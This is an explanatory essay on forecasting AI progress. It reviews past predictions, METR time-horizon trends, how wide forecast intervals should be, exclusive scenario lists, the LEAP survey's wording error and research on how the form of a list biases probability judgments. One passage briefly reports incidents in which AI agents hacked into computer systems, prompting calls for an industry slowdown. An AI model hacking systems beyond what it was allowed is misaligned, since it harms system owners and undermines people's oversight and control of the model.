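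Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has a mixed record. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not reach human-level generality by the end of 2029. Marcus proposed five tests:

- understanding a film;
- understanding a novel;
- cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description;
- turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

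Musk would have won the bet if an AI passed three, but he did not accept it. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries, so Marcus could win even if models become very reliable at software and mathematics.

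Marcus was largely right about 2024. That March he predicted that several companies would match GPT-4, that prices would fall, that GPT-5 would be missing or disappointing, and that nobody would stop models from making things up. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, and models still invented facts. He also predicted no massive advance, but OpenAI previewed o1 in September. His worst miss came in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics and Marcus, according to Todd, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

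In early 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued that autoregressive language models cannot plan or check their own plans by themselves. Much of their evidence came from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a program has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When the researchers gave the objects and moves unrelated names, it solved almost none, which suggested that it relied on familiar wording.

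That September, the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, though it also did worse on disguised versions.

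Kambhampati can reply that a reasoning model such as o1 is a different kind of system. His claim was about one type of model and gave no date, so it may still be true as he wrote it. But a reader in early 2024 who took it to mean that AI products would not plan well soon would have been wrong within the year. Readers can make the same mistake with LeCun's argument about compounding errors, because a limit on one design is little help in predicting when AI will reason reliably unless developers are unable to change the design.

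In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) noted that events had quickly disproved many prominent claims about what people could do and AI could not. He concluded that AI no longer had stable, well-understood limitations. This supports doubting claims that AI cannot do something, but it gives much less support to any particular date, because a limitation can disappear in one year or in ten.

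### Promises that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger also tracks predictions by people who expected too much. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 cases, and only the Olympiad prediction had come true. Three of the other four came from company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within months. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

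Musk's prediction was clearly wrong. Altman said that people "may" see the first such agents, which is hard to prove wrong and so is hardly a forecast. Amodei's prediction is also hard to judge, partly because its wording leaves open whose code counts and how much editing a person may do.

In the fourth miss, the grading changed the claim. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger graded this by whether demand for radiologists fell, but their number in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't directly test his claim about performance, because a model could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them.

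### Which errors recur

Forecasters have most often underestimated progress on tasks whose results a program can check. The largest underestimates were in mathematics, and several others were in programming and hacking. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks with less checkable answers may not have sped up as much. METR's November results show the same division. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped develop the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

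Company heads have tended to predict advances too early, particularly AI taking over whole jobs. Such forecasts depend on both the models' abilities and how quickly firms adopt them. Even bullish forecasters underestimated AI revenue, though, so large sales evidently don't require AI to replace many workers.

Several errors came from common bad habits. Some superforecasters started from old scores in 2022. LEAP's experts stayed close to an old trend after newer measurements had pointed to a faster one. Forecasters also sometimes overestimated progress after a single impressive release, as they did on FrontierMath after o3.

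Correcting for last year's error doesn't reliably help either. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had overestimated 2025 results on most of its benchmarks. By March, she thought her 2026 forecast for METR's 50% horizon was much too low.

### How selection exaggerates the pattern

The Ledger deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, so its success rate of one in five is a poor guide to forecasts in general. The annual State of AI Report (2026) is a useful comparison because it grades every prediction in its own series. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, so 48% were full hits.

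The report grades its own predictions and attaches no probabilities to them, so nobody can say whether 48% is a good score. The misses are still informative, because many were errors of timing. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2024, but the prediction came true later. The miss could be mistaken for hype, although the underlying idea was sound.

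Timing creates a bias in the opposite direction. Events can show that a forecast is too low long before its deadline, but can't show that it is too high until the deadline arrives. By October 2026, Todd could already count his 32% forecast for FrontierMath as a miss, but not his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2026, which he suspected was too high. A review done before the deadlines will therefore find too many underestimates. The LEAP forecast of the 80% horizon is one of them, and it would be fairer to judge it alongside all the panel's other forecasts for the same date.

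The choice of benchmarks also affects how forecasts turn out. People write forecasting questions about tests that interest AI companies, and companies train their models to do well on those tests. Few people now ask about adversarial CIFAR-10, on which progress was slower than forecast in 2022. Because one advance, such as reasoning models, raises scores on many benchmarks at once, ten underestimates in the same year may amount to only two or three independent surprises.

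Even with these caveats, the evidence that forecasters have underestimated progress on checkable tasks is still fairly strong. They did so in the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament, whose organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The evidence is weaker for 2025, when a group that expected rapid progress came close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

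METR's tasks are mostly checkable, so the record supports using the recent trend for the running question instead of moving halfway back to the seven-month trend. It doesn't support a further correction for past forecasters' pessimism, because forecasts of faster progress than the trend, including *AI 2027*, have overshot about as often as others have undershot. The forecaster's median can stay at 14 months, with a range wide enough to allow for errors in both directions.

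## Deciding how wide a near-term forecast should be

A forecaster whose median is 14 months could give a 90% interval of 12 to 17 months or 4 to 60 months. To choose between them, she has to judge how far off forecasts like hers usually are.

Even careful forecasters make their ranges too narrow. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's highest 50% horizon with a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve when measured in doublings, her 90% interval would have been about 9 to 63 hours. By March she guessed that agents would pass 100 hours on tasks like METR's, which had less than a 1% chance under the same curve. METR may never be able to check that guess, because Cotra doubts that it can build enough long tasks in time. But new evidence should rarely move a forecaster that far in two months if the original range was wide enough.

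### What makes the next year or two hard to predict

A trend reflects only the methods that developers have already used. When METR first reported a seven-month doubling time in 2025, it said progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported the faster figure. Although reasoning models were already on sale, forecasters still couldn't tell whether the pace had changed. The post predicts that the boost from reinforcement learning will fade in 2026 or 2027.

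Evidence from Anthropic points the other way so far. METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on Anthropic's own capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up on that index. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. A forecast for the next two years has to allow for both a further speed-up and a return to the older pace.

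The way METR measures tasks could also produce a jump. Cotra observes that one person has to do a one-hour debugging job from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might complete much longer projects by splitting them up, which would sharply raise their measured horizons. The running question's 64-hour threshold is close to that 80-hour level. Cotra doubts that splitting projects would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

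Outsiders also work from old information. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR's report came out on 5 November. These models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue this. Like METR's publishing delays, a steady delay between training and release would cancel out in the running question, but companies can change that delay from one model to the next.

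Companies might also slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown after several incidents in which AI agents hacked into computer systems. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR's trend includes no industry-wide slowdown, so a forecaster can't use past data to estimate how likely one is or how long it would last.

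Scores near a ceiling cause a different problem. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while a rise from 89% to 99% multiplies them by 12. Time horizon estimates also become unreliable near a ceiling, as Claude Opus 4.6's did. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example. The model's fitted 50% horizon was 150 minutes on questions it had to answer without written working. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, three doublings lower. That assumption may be wrong, so 19 minutes is not necessarily the better figure.

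METR's 80% horizons are less affected by this problem because they are shorter. Even so, METR wrote in March 2026 that they should perhaps be about 20% higher and that an increase of up to 50% was hard to rule out. At the recent pace, horizons grow by 50% in about two months. METR also treats the human completion times as exact when calculating its published intervals. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%.

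### Twenty questions can carry as little evidence as two

A forecaster who checks her ranges by counting how often she is right across many AI questions may have less evidence than she thinks, because one cause can push many answers in the same direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster describes being surprised by Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, then surprised again in the same direction by Opus 4.6. If the same improvement in training helped all three models, the surprises are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

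Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If each pair of errors among n questions has correlation r, the average error is as uncertain as the average of this many independent errors:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions count as about 2 independent questions (20 ÷ 10.5). Even a thousand would count as no more than 2, because half of the variation comes from a shared cause that averaging can't remove. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 questions would count as about 7.

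The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and the true value probably differs from year to year. Forecasters underestimated scores on both MATH and MMLU in 2022, but in 2025 they underestimated scores on Cybench and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster learns more from questions about different years, or about topics as different as hacking and public opinion, than from another mathematics benchmark.

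### How little ten forecasts prove

The table compares two forecasters who each give ten independent 90% intervals. One is calibrated, and the other's intervals contain the answer only 70% of the time.

| Misses out of ten | Calibrated forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 3% |
| One | 39% | 12% |
| Two | 19% | 23% |
| Three or more | 7% | 62% |

A judge who called anyone with three or more misses overconfident would wrongly accuse 7% of calibrated forecasters and fail to identify 38% of the overconfident ones. Milder overconfidence is even harder to detect. If a forecaster's intervals contain the answer 80% of the time, the judge needs roughly 80 independent forecasts to detect the overconfidence in four cases out of five while wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster only one time in twenty.

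Correlation makes a small record even less informative. If the ten errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, a calibrated forecaster has three or more misses about 12% of the time and none about half the time. The 80% intervals in the AI Digest survey did reasonably well on five benchmarks in 2025, which is encouraging. But if those errors also had a correlation of 0.5, the five results would give less information than two independent ones, too little to show that the same people will be calibrated in 2027.

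### Carlini's exercise

Researchers can detect overconfidence before any outcomes are known. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed answers to 30 questions he had put to readers of his website in late 2024. The questions concerned AI in 2027 and 2030, and ranged from the value of leading AI companies to whether people would be able to buy a robot to do their laundry. Carlini asked for 90% intervals, whereas most surveys ask for a best guess.

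Carlini asked readers to forecast what percentage of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would have beaten. They gave narrow intervals in such different places that no single percentage fell inside more than half of them, so at least half of the readers must be wrong whatever the correct answer is. A reader with no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been certain of being right. Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought language models would never be useful.

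Many calibrated people can be wrong together on one question, for example because of a surprise nobody foresaw. But they can't be calibrated as a group if, on question after question, half of their intervals are bound to miss whatever the outcome. This is true even if the outcomes are correlated. It doesn't show which readers were overconfident, though, and people answering a voluntary survey may have thought less carefully than they would have with money at stake.

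When Carlini wrote in February 2025, it was too early to grade the answers because the first deadlines fall in 2027. But he noted that OpenAI's o3 probably already scored above 90% on the programming question. If so, every interval with an upper limit below 90% will probably miss.

### Predicting scores from computing power

A forecaster could justify a narrower range if she had a more reliable predictor of scores than the date. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen tested the computing power used in training. He fitted curves to the results of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, his predictions had a mean error of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 for individual tasks. The average is easier to predict because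 some of the errors on separate tasks cancel out.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The probability a model assigns to the right answer rises fairly smoothly with computing power. But whether the model chooses that answer also depends on how much probability it assigns to the particular wrong answers offered, which is much harder to predict.

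Newer tests give little reason for more confidence. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues used a statistical method to predict that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026, which was 6 points too high. The AI Digest respondents' forecast was 7 points too high. Both forecasts may have been too high because they didn't allow for the benchmark's faulty tests.

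Predictions from computing power also leave out changes in method. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a forecast of Anthropic's scores from training compute alone would have missed the acceleration. Such predictions are most useful for the next model in a familiar series, and they don't justify a much narrower range for the running question.

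### A procedure for setting the width

The forecaster can base her range on the errors that people have made in similar forecasts:

1. Collect forecasts made about a year ahead, and divide the actual progress by the forecast progress in each case.
2. Use the spread of those ratios as the starting width.
3. Add separate allowances for a jump and for a halt.
4. Test each end of the range by asking which side of a bet she would take.

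Ratios let her combine different benchmarks. A ratio of 2 means progress was twice as fast as forecast, so the wait for a fixed target would be half as long. She measures progress by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer for benchmarks scored in percentages, and by the number of doublings for time horizons.

The forecasts for the end of 2025 give ratios of 0.5 for SWE-bench Verified, 1.0 for FrontierMath, 1.1 for RE-Bench (in raw points), 1.4 for OSWorld and 1.9 for Cybench. *AI 2027*'s published curve for METR's 80% horizon gives 0.7. She leaves out the LEAP forecast for the end of 2026 because its deadline has not arrived.

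These six ratios centre on 1, and their standard deviation is a factor of about 1.6. On a bell curve, 90% of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, here a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. With a median of 14.4 months, the starting 90% interval is about 6 to 33 months.

### The interval for the running question

None of the six ratios reflects a jump as large as the one on MATH in 2022, when progress was about four times the forecast. Since 2021, at least two advances, Minerva and the first reasoning models, have caused very large jumps on some benchmarks. Another such advance would matter here only if it came early and improved results on METR's tasks, so 10% is a reasonable probability for it. In that case the forecaster halves the waiting time, because METR's doubling time also roughly halved after reasoning models arrived.

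She gives another 15% to scenarios with a one-year delay. Companies might slow down together or hold back their best models, or METR might need the time to prepare longer tasks. The remaining 75% keeps the original spread. Both allowances are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably double or halve either one. Combining the three groups moves the median to about 15 months and gives a 90% interval of about 5½ to 36 months.

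Six errors from a single year are weak evidence for how wide the range should be, especially since some of them share causes. She therefore rounds the range outwards to 5–40 months. Counting from 1 December 2026, that runs from the start of May 2027 to the start of April 2030.

This interval assumes that METR eventually publishes a value above the threshold, which it might not. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure", and Cotra wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down for tasks that take several weeks. If the forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance, an unconditional 90% interval has no finite upper end, because more than 5% of the probability lies beyond every date. It is clearer to state the two parts separately, as a 10% chance of never and an interval of 5 to 40 months otherwise.

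To test the lower end, she imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $100. She wins the first if METR publishes the value within five months, and the second if she draws the only red ball from a bag of 20. If she prefers the first bet, she thinks the chance of publication by then is above 5% and should move the lower end earlier. If she prefers the second, she should move it later, and if she has no preference, she should leave it where it is.

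Five months would require a doubling every five or six weeks. Some well-informed people might still bet on that happening. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, as saying that an "intelligence explosion" now seems likely in 2027. But the article reports that most people in the AI safety community consider extreme risks more likely in a few years than in a few months. And even if a model were capable enough by May, METR may not yet have the tasks to measure it. Five percent seems about right.

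The upper end of the range, 40 months, would mean one doubling every ten months, which is slower than any overall trend METR has reported. Someone might still expect that pace if they think longer tasks require judgment that models can't learn from automatic checks. The forecaster doesn't rule it out, but she gives at most a 5% chance that METR's measurements will first pass the threshold after April 2030.

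### The cost of going too wide

Forecasters are often overconfident, but a range can also be too wide. Suppose she multiplied and divided her 15-month median by ten, which gives 1.5 to 150 months. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve of that width, she would be giving a 7% chance that the sixteenfold increase will take more than ten years, and a chance of about one in eight that METR will publish it within three months. That would require a doubling about every three weeks. Anyone who knew the subject would happily bet against it at those odds, and she would lose money on average.

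A range that wide is also of little use for planning. thezvi argues that plans should work if AI advances very rapidly in 2027 and should still have a fallback if it takes longer. A 90% interval of 5 to 40 months supports preparing for both. Someone planning around an interval of 1.5 to 150 months would also have to prepare for a breakthrough by mid-January and for a wait of more than a decade, which would take time and money from the more likely cases.

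## Listing scenarios that exclude one another and leave nothing out

An interval of 5 to 40 months is hard to act on by itself. A firm that wants to reorganise next year's work around AI agents needs the probability that METR's figure will pass the threshold within a year. A regulator drafting a five-year law needs the probability for a longer period. The forecaster can give both probabilities once she has listed the possible outcomes so that exactly one must come true.

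She can build such a list in four steps:

1. Choose a quantity that has only one value in any given future, such as the date on which METR first publishes a qualifying time horizon.
2. Cut its range into pieces, and state which piece each boundary belongs to.
3. Add an item for futures in which the quantity has no value, for instance because METR never publishes such a horizon.
4. Look for a future that fits two items or none, and repair the list if there is one.

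The word "first" in step 1 keeps the scenarios from overlapping. Without it, 2027 and 2028 would both be correct answers if METR published a qualifying horizon in each year.

### Cutting by date, by level or by cause

The running question cuts the future by date, which suits people who want to know how long they have to prepare. Someone planning for a fixed date may prefer to cut by level. She could take the highest 80% horizon that METR has published by 1 December 2028 and compare it with the starting value:

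- less than 4 times as long;
- at least 4 times, but less than 16;
- at least 16 times, but less than 64;
- at least 64 times.

The scenarios in this list also exclude one another and leave nothing out, because there is still a highest value even if METR stops publishing. A horizon at least 16 times the starting value by December 2028 is the same event as a wait of two years or less, so both lists should give it the same probability.

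A list of causes is much harder to get right, because better training methods, more computing power and AI's own contribution to research could all speed up progress at once. Experts may also never agree on which mattered most, just as METR and Naam explain Anthropic's acceleration differently.

The forecaster's interval came partly from a list of causes. She gave 10% to another large technical advance, 15% to a one-year delay and 75% to everything else. But companies could make the advance and then hold back the models that use it. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1.5%, and an exclusive version of her list would be:

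| | No one-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| No large advance | 76.5% | 13.5% |
| Large advance | 8.5% | 1.5% |

The overlap was too small to matter for the width of her interval. But if each event had a 50% chance, both would happen in a quarter of futures. Each further cause doubles the number of combinations, so a list covering five causes would need 32 items. Causes are therefore more useful as reasons for expecting a particular date than as items on the list.

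### Stories with several details

Scenario writers often combine a date, a cause and a consequence in one story. Someone might offer these three:

- Models keep improving at the recent pace, METR publishes a qualifying horizon in 2027, and companies hand week-long projects to agents.
- Models remain poor at work that needs judgment, and METR publishes no such horizon before 2029.
- The leading companies agree to hold back their best models, and METR publishes no such horizon before 2029.

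The last two stories could both come true. None of the three covers a future in which METR publishes the horizon in 2028, or one in which METR publishes it in 2027 but companies keep people in charge of week-long projects. The forecaster must decide where such futures belong before giving the stories probabilities that sum to one.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less probable. The chances of independent details multiply, like those of steps in a task, so ten details with a 90% chance each will all come true only 35% of the time. A forecaster can avoid this problem by using one feature, such as the date, to decide which scenario was correct and treating the rest as illustration. Or she can ask which scenario will be closest to what happens, as the LEAP survey did.

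### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

In the first of its 2025 surveys, LEAP gave its panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Each ran to several paragraphs and covered many kinds of work:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in a new way | Runs laboratories with human assistants and improves existing technology quickly | Finishes years of research in months or less |
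| Freelance programming | Does about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Does almost all jobs of up to five days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would accept | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | Still can't drive everywhere | Goes anywhere a human driver can | Far safer than people, and drives off-road |
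| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, about as well as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

An ability counted if some AI system could do the work for no more than a human professional's pay, and typically at least as reliably, even if nobody used the system.

LEAP then asked its panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar one, to make that choice in December 2030. On average, the experts expected 28% to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

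The paper's first version, released on 10 November 2025, reported these percentages as chances. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that progress would level off near the abilities of the time. The institute's announcement left out the wording about the closest match and reported a 23% chance of a rapid scenario.

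Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected first that the list had no scenario slower than "slow". The slow scenario already includes robots that load dishwashers, although Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. A panelist who shared that view would still have had to predict that nearly everyone would choose "slow". The first report would then have presented that answer as near-certainty about an outcome the panelist thought almost impossible.

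Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. He said that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. His first point closes the gap in the list, but it doesn't answer Bouchard's other worry, that the descriptions anchored panelists by presenting large advances as the least anyone should expect. To test that, LEAP would have to give some of its panelists a different list and compare the answers.

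Bouchard later raised a separate objection, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, a panelist who expected 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would write down 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that prediction.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the report had mixed up three different questions:

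- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked the third question, but a footnote described it as the second, and the main text reported the answers as if LEAP had asked the first. Answers to these questions can differ widely. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

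The best answer to the third question depends on how LEAP scores it. Under squared error, her best answer is the average of the shares she thinks possible, which is about 35% in a similar example from titotal. Under absolute error, it is the median, which is about 20% in that example. According to titotal, LEAP used squared error, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

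The same arithmetic also works backwards, from an expert's answer to the probability it implies. Suppose she reports the average share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid", and thinks that share would be 90% after rapid progress and 20% otherwise. An answer of 23% then implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, the same answer implies a 23% chance. Nobody knows which probability is closer to what LEAP's experts meant, or how many of them noticed what LEAP had asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said afterwards that he had misread the question.

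Ezra Karger, another co-author of the report, defended asking about the panel. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, so LEAP can score a question about the panel's vote but not one about progress itself. The format also lets a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens report separately what he expects others to say. Karger added that the error concerned one question and had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the other results stood, but replied that one number can't measure both what a person expects of AI and what she thinks of the panel. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and adding questions about the panel that LEAP could score.

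By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. Both now give 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The corrected sentence is accurate, but readers can't tell from that figure how likely rapid progress is.

### What "best matches" leaves open

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios but asked for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated how likely a panel of experts was to judge each scenario the best overall match for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. The average answers were:

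| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These numbers are probabilities, so they avoid LEAP's main problem. They still depend on the panel's judgment and on what counts as the best-matching scenario.

If AI progress were placed on a single scale, with the slow scenario at 1, the moderate one at 2 and the rapid one at 3, everything below 1.5 would best match "slow", including a world in which progress had stopped in 2025. Everything above 2.5 would best match "rapid", including worlds that fall somewhat short of its description and worlds far beyond it. The economists' 14% therefore includes futures in which the rapid scenario does not fully come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, mostly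 keeps the "most closely match" wording but also refers to a 14% chance of the rapid scenario "materializing", which is a stronger claim.

AI will not progress at the same rate in every ability. In 2030 it might outperform every freelance programmer, as in the rapid scenario, while robots still need help with the dishwasher, as in the slow one. Panelists who care most about software would then choose a different scenario from those who care most about robots. Asking which scenario "best matches" the outcome makes everyone choose just one, so the probabilities can sum to one, but each judge must decide how much each ability counts.

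This also affects forecasts that assume a scenario. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s after rapid progress, compared with 2.5% overall. Someone picturing the full rapid scenario would probably forecast more growth than someone picturing a world only slightly closer to that scenario than to the others. The 14% covers both worlds, so a reader who combines it with the 3.5% may be combining answers about different futures.

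On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%. This result depends least on these details, because a judge has to decide only whether the world is closer to "slow" or to one of the other two scenarios. But the economists disagreed widely. For the moderate scenario alone, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 31.5% to 64.5%.

The LEAP experts gave "rapid" a 23% probability, and the economists gave it 14%. The two groups answered different questions at different times, so the difference doesn't establish that economists are more sceptical about AI.

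### How the form of a list changes the answers

Even a list that is exclusive and exhaustive can distort the probabilities people give. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of reasons a car fails to start. They asked people to imagine 100 such failures and estimate how many had each cause. Some saw the full diagram, and others saw one of two versions with three causes removed. Every version ended with "all other problems", so people who saw a shortened diagram should have counted failures from the missing causes there.

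| Cause | Full diagram | First shortened version | Second shortened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Vandalism | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 8% | 47% | 61% |

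When causes were left off the diagram, people gave most of their probability to the causes that remained. Professional mechanics also allowed too little for the missing causes. Asking people to think about how complete the diagram was helped only partly. A forecaster who lists five routes to faster progress and leaves slower progress under "other" will probably make the same mistake and give slower progress too little probability.

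The opposite happens when a list describes one possibility in several pieces. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained both effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s stands for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

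s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a description into parts usually raises the total probability people assign to it, because each part brings to mind cases that the broad description did not. In one experiment by Tversky and Koehler, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a particular cause. They gave "natural causes" 58%. When asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, they gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Unnatural causes got 32% as a single category but 53% when divided into accidents, homicides and others, with accidents alone getting 32%.

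Natural causes accounted for about 92% of American deaths, so dividing that category made the students' estimates more accurate, while dividing unnatural causes made them less accurate. Listing an item in more detail makes it seem more probable, whether or not the higher estimate is more accurate.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another reason in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), which is that people start by giving every item on a list an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. In five studies, they divided the same possibilities in different ways, and people's answers moved towards equal shares for the items on whichever list they saw. This happened with both separate events and ranges of a number. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it to some degree.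 Fox and Clemen argued that earlier explanations, such as listed causes coming to mind more easily, could not fully account for their results.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of a qualifying horizon within a year, but her answer moves a quarter of the way towards equal shares. Her answer would then depend on the list:

| List | Equal share for "within a year" | Her answer |
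|---|---|---|
| Within a year; later or never | 50% | 35% |
| Within a year; four later periods | 20% | 27.5% |
| Each of the next twelve months; later or never | 92% | 46% |

The figure of a quarter is an illustration, and the pull toward equal shares will vary between people, but it could affect how readers interpret the economists' figures. With three scenarios, equal shares are 33% each. If the economists' answers had moved a quarter of the way toward 33%, their 14% for "rapid" would reflect a belief of about 8%. Adding a fourth scenario for progress slower than "slow" would probably have changed all three averages, even though the wording "best matches" already covered such worlds.

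### All tasks or all occupations

Differences due to wording can be even larger. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median date was 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their median date was 2116.

Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Murphy thinks one could reasonably dispute that tasks and occupations are equivalent, for instance because a job may involve more than its separate tasks. That might explain a gap of a few years, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain unless the wording affected the answers. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered when machines would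 take over several specific jobs, which may have reminded them of work that is hard to automate.

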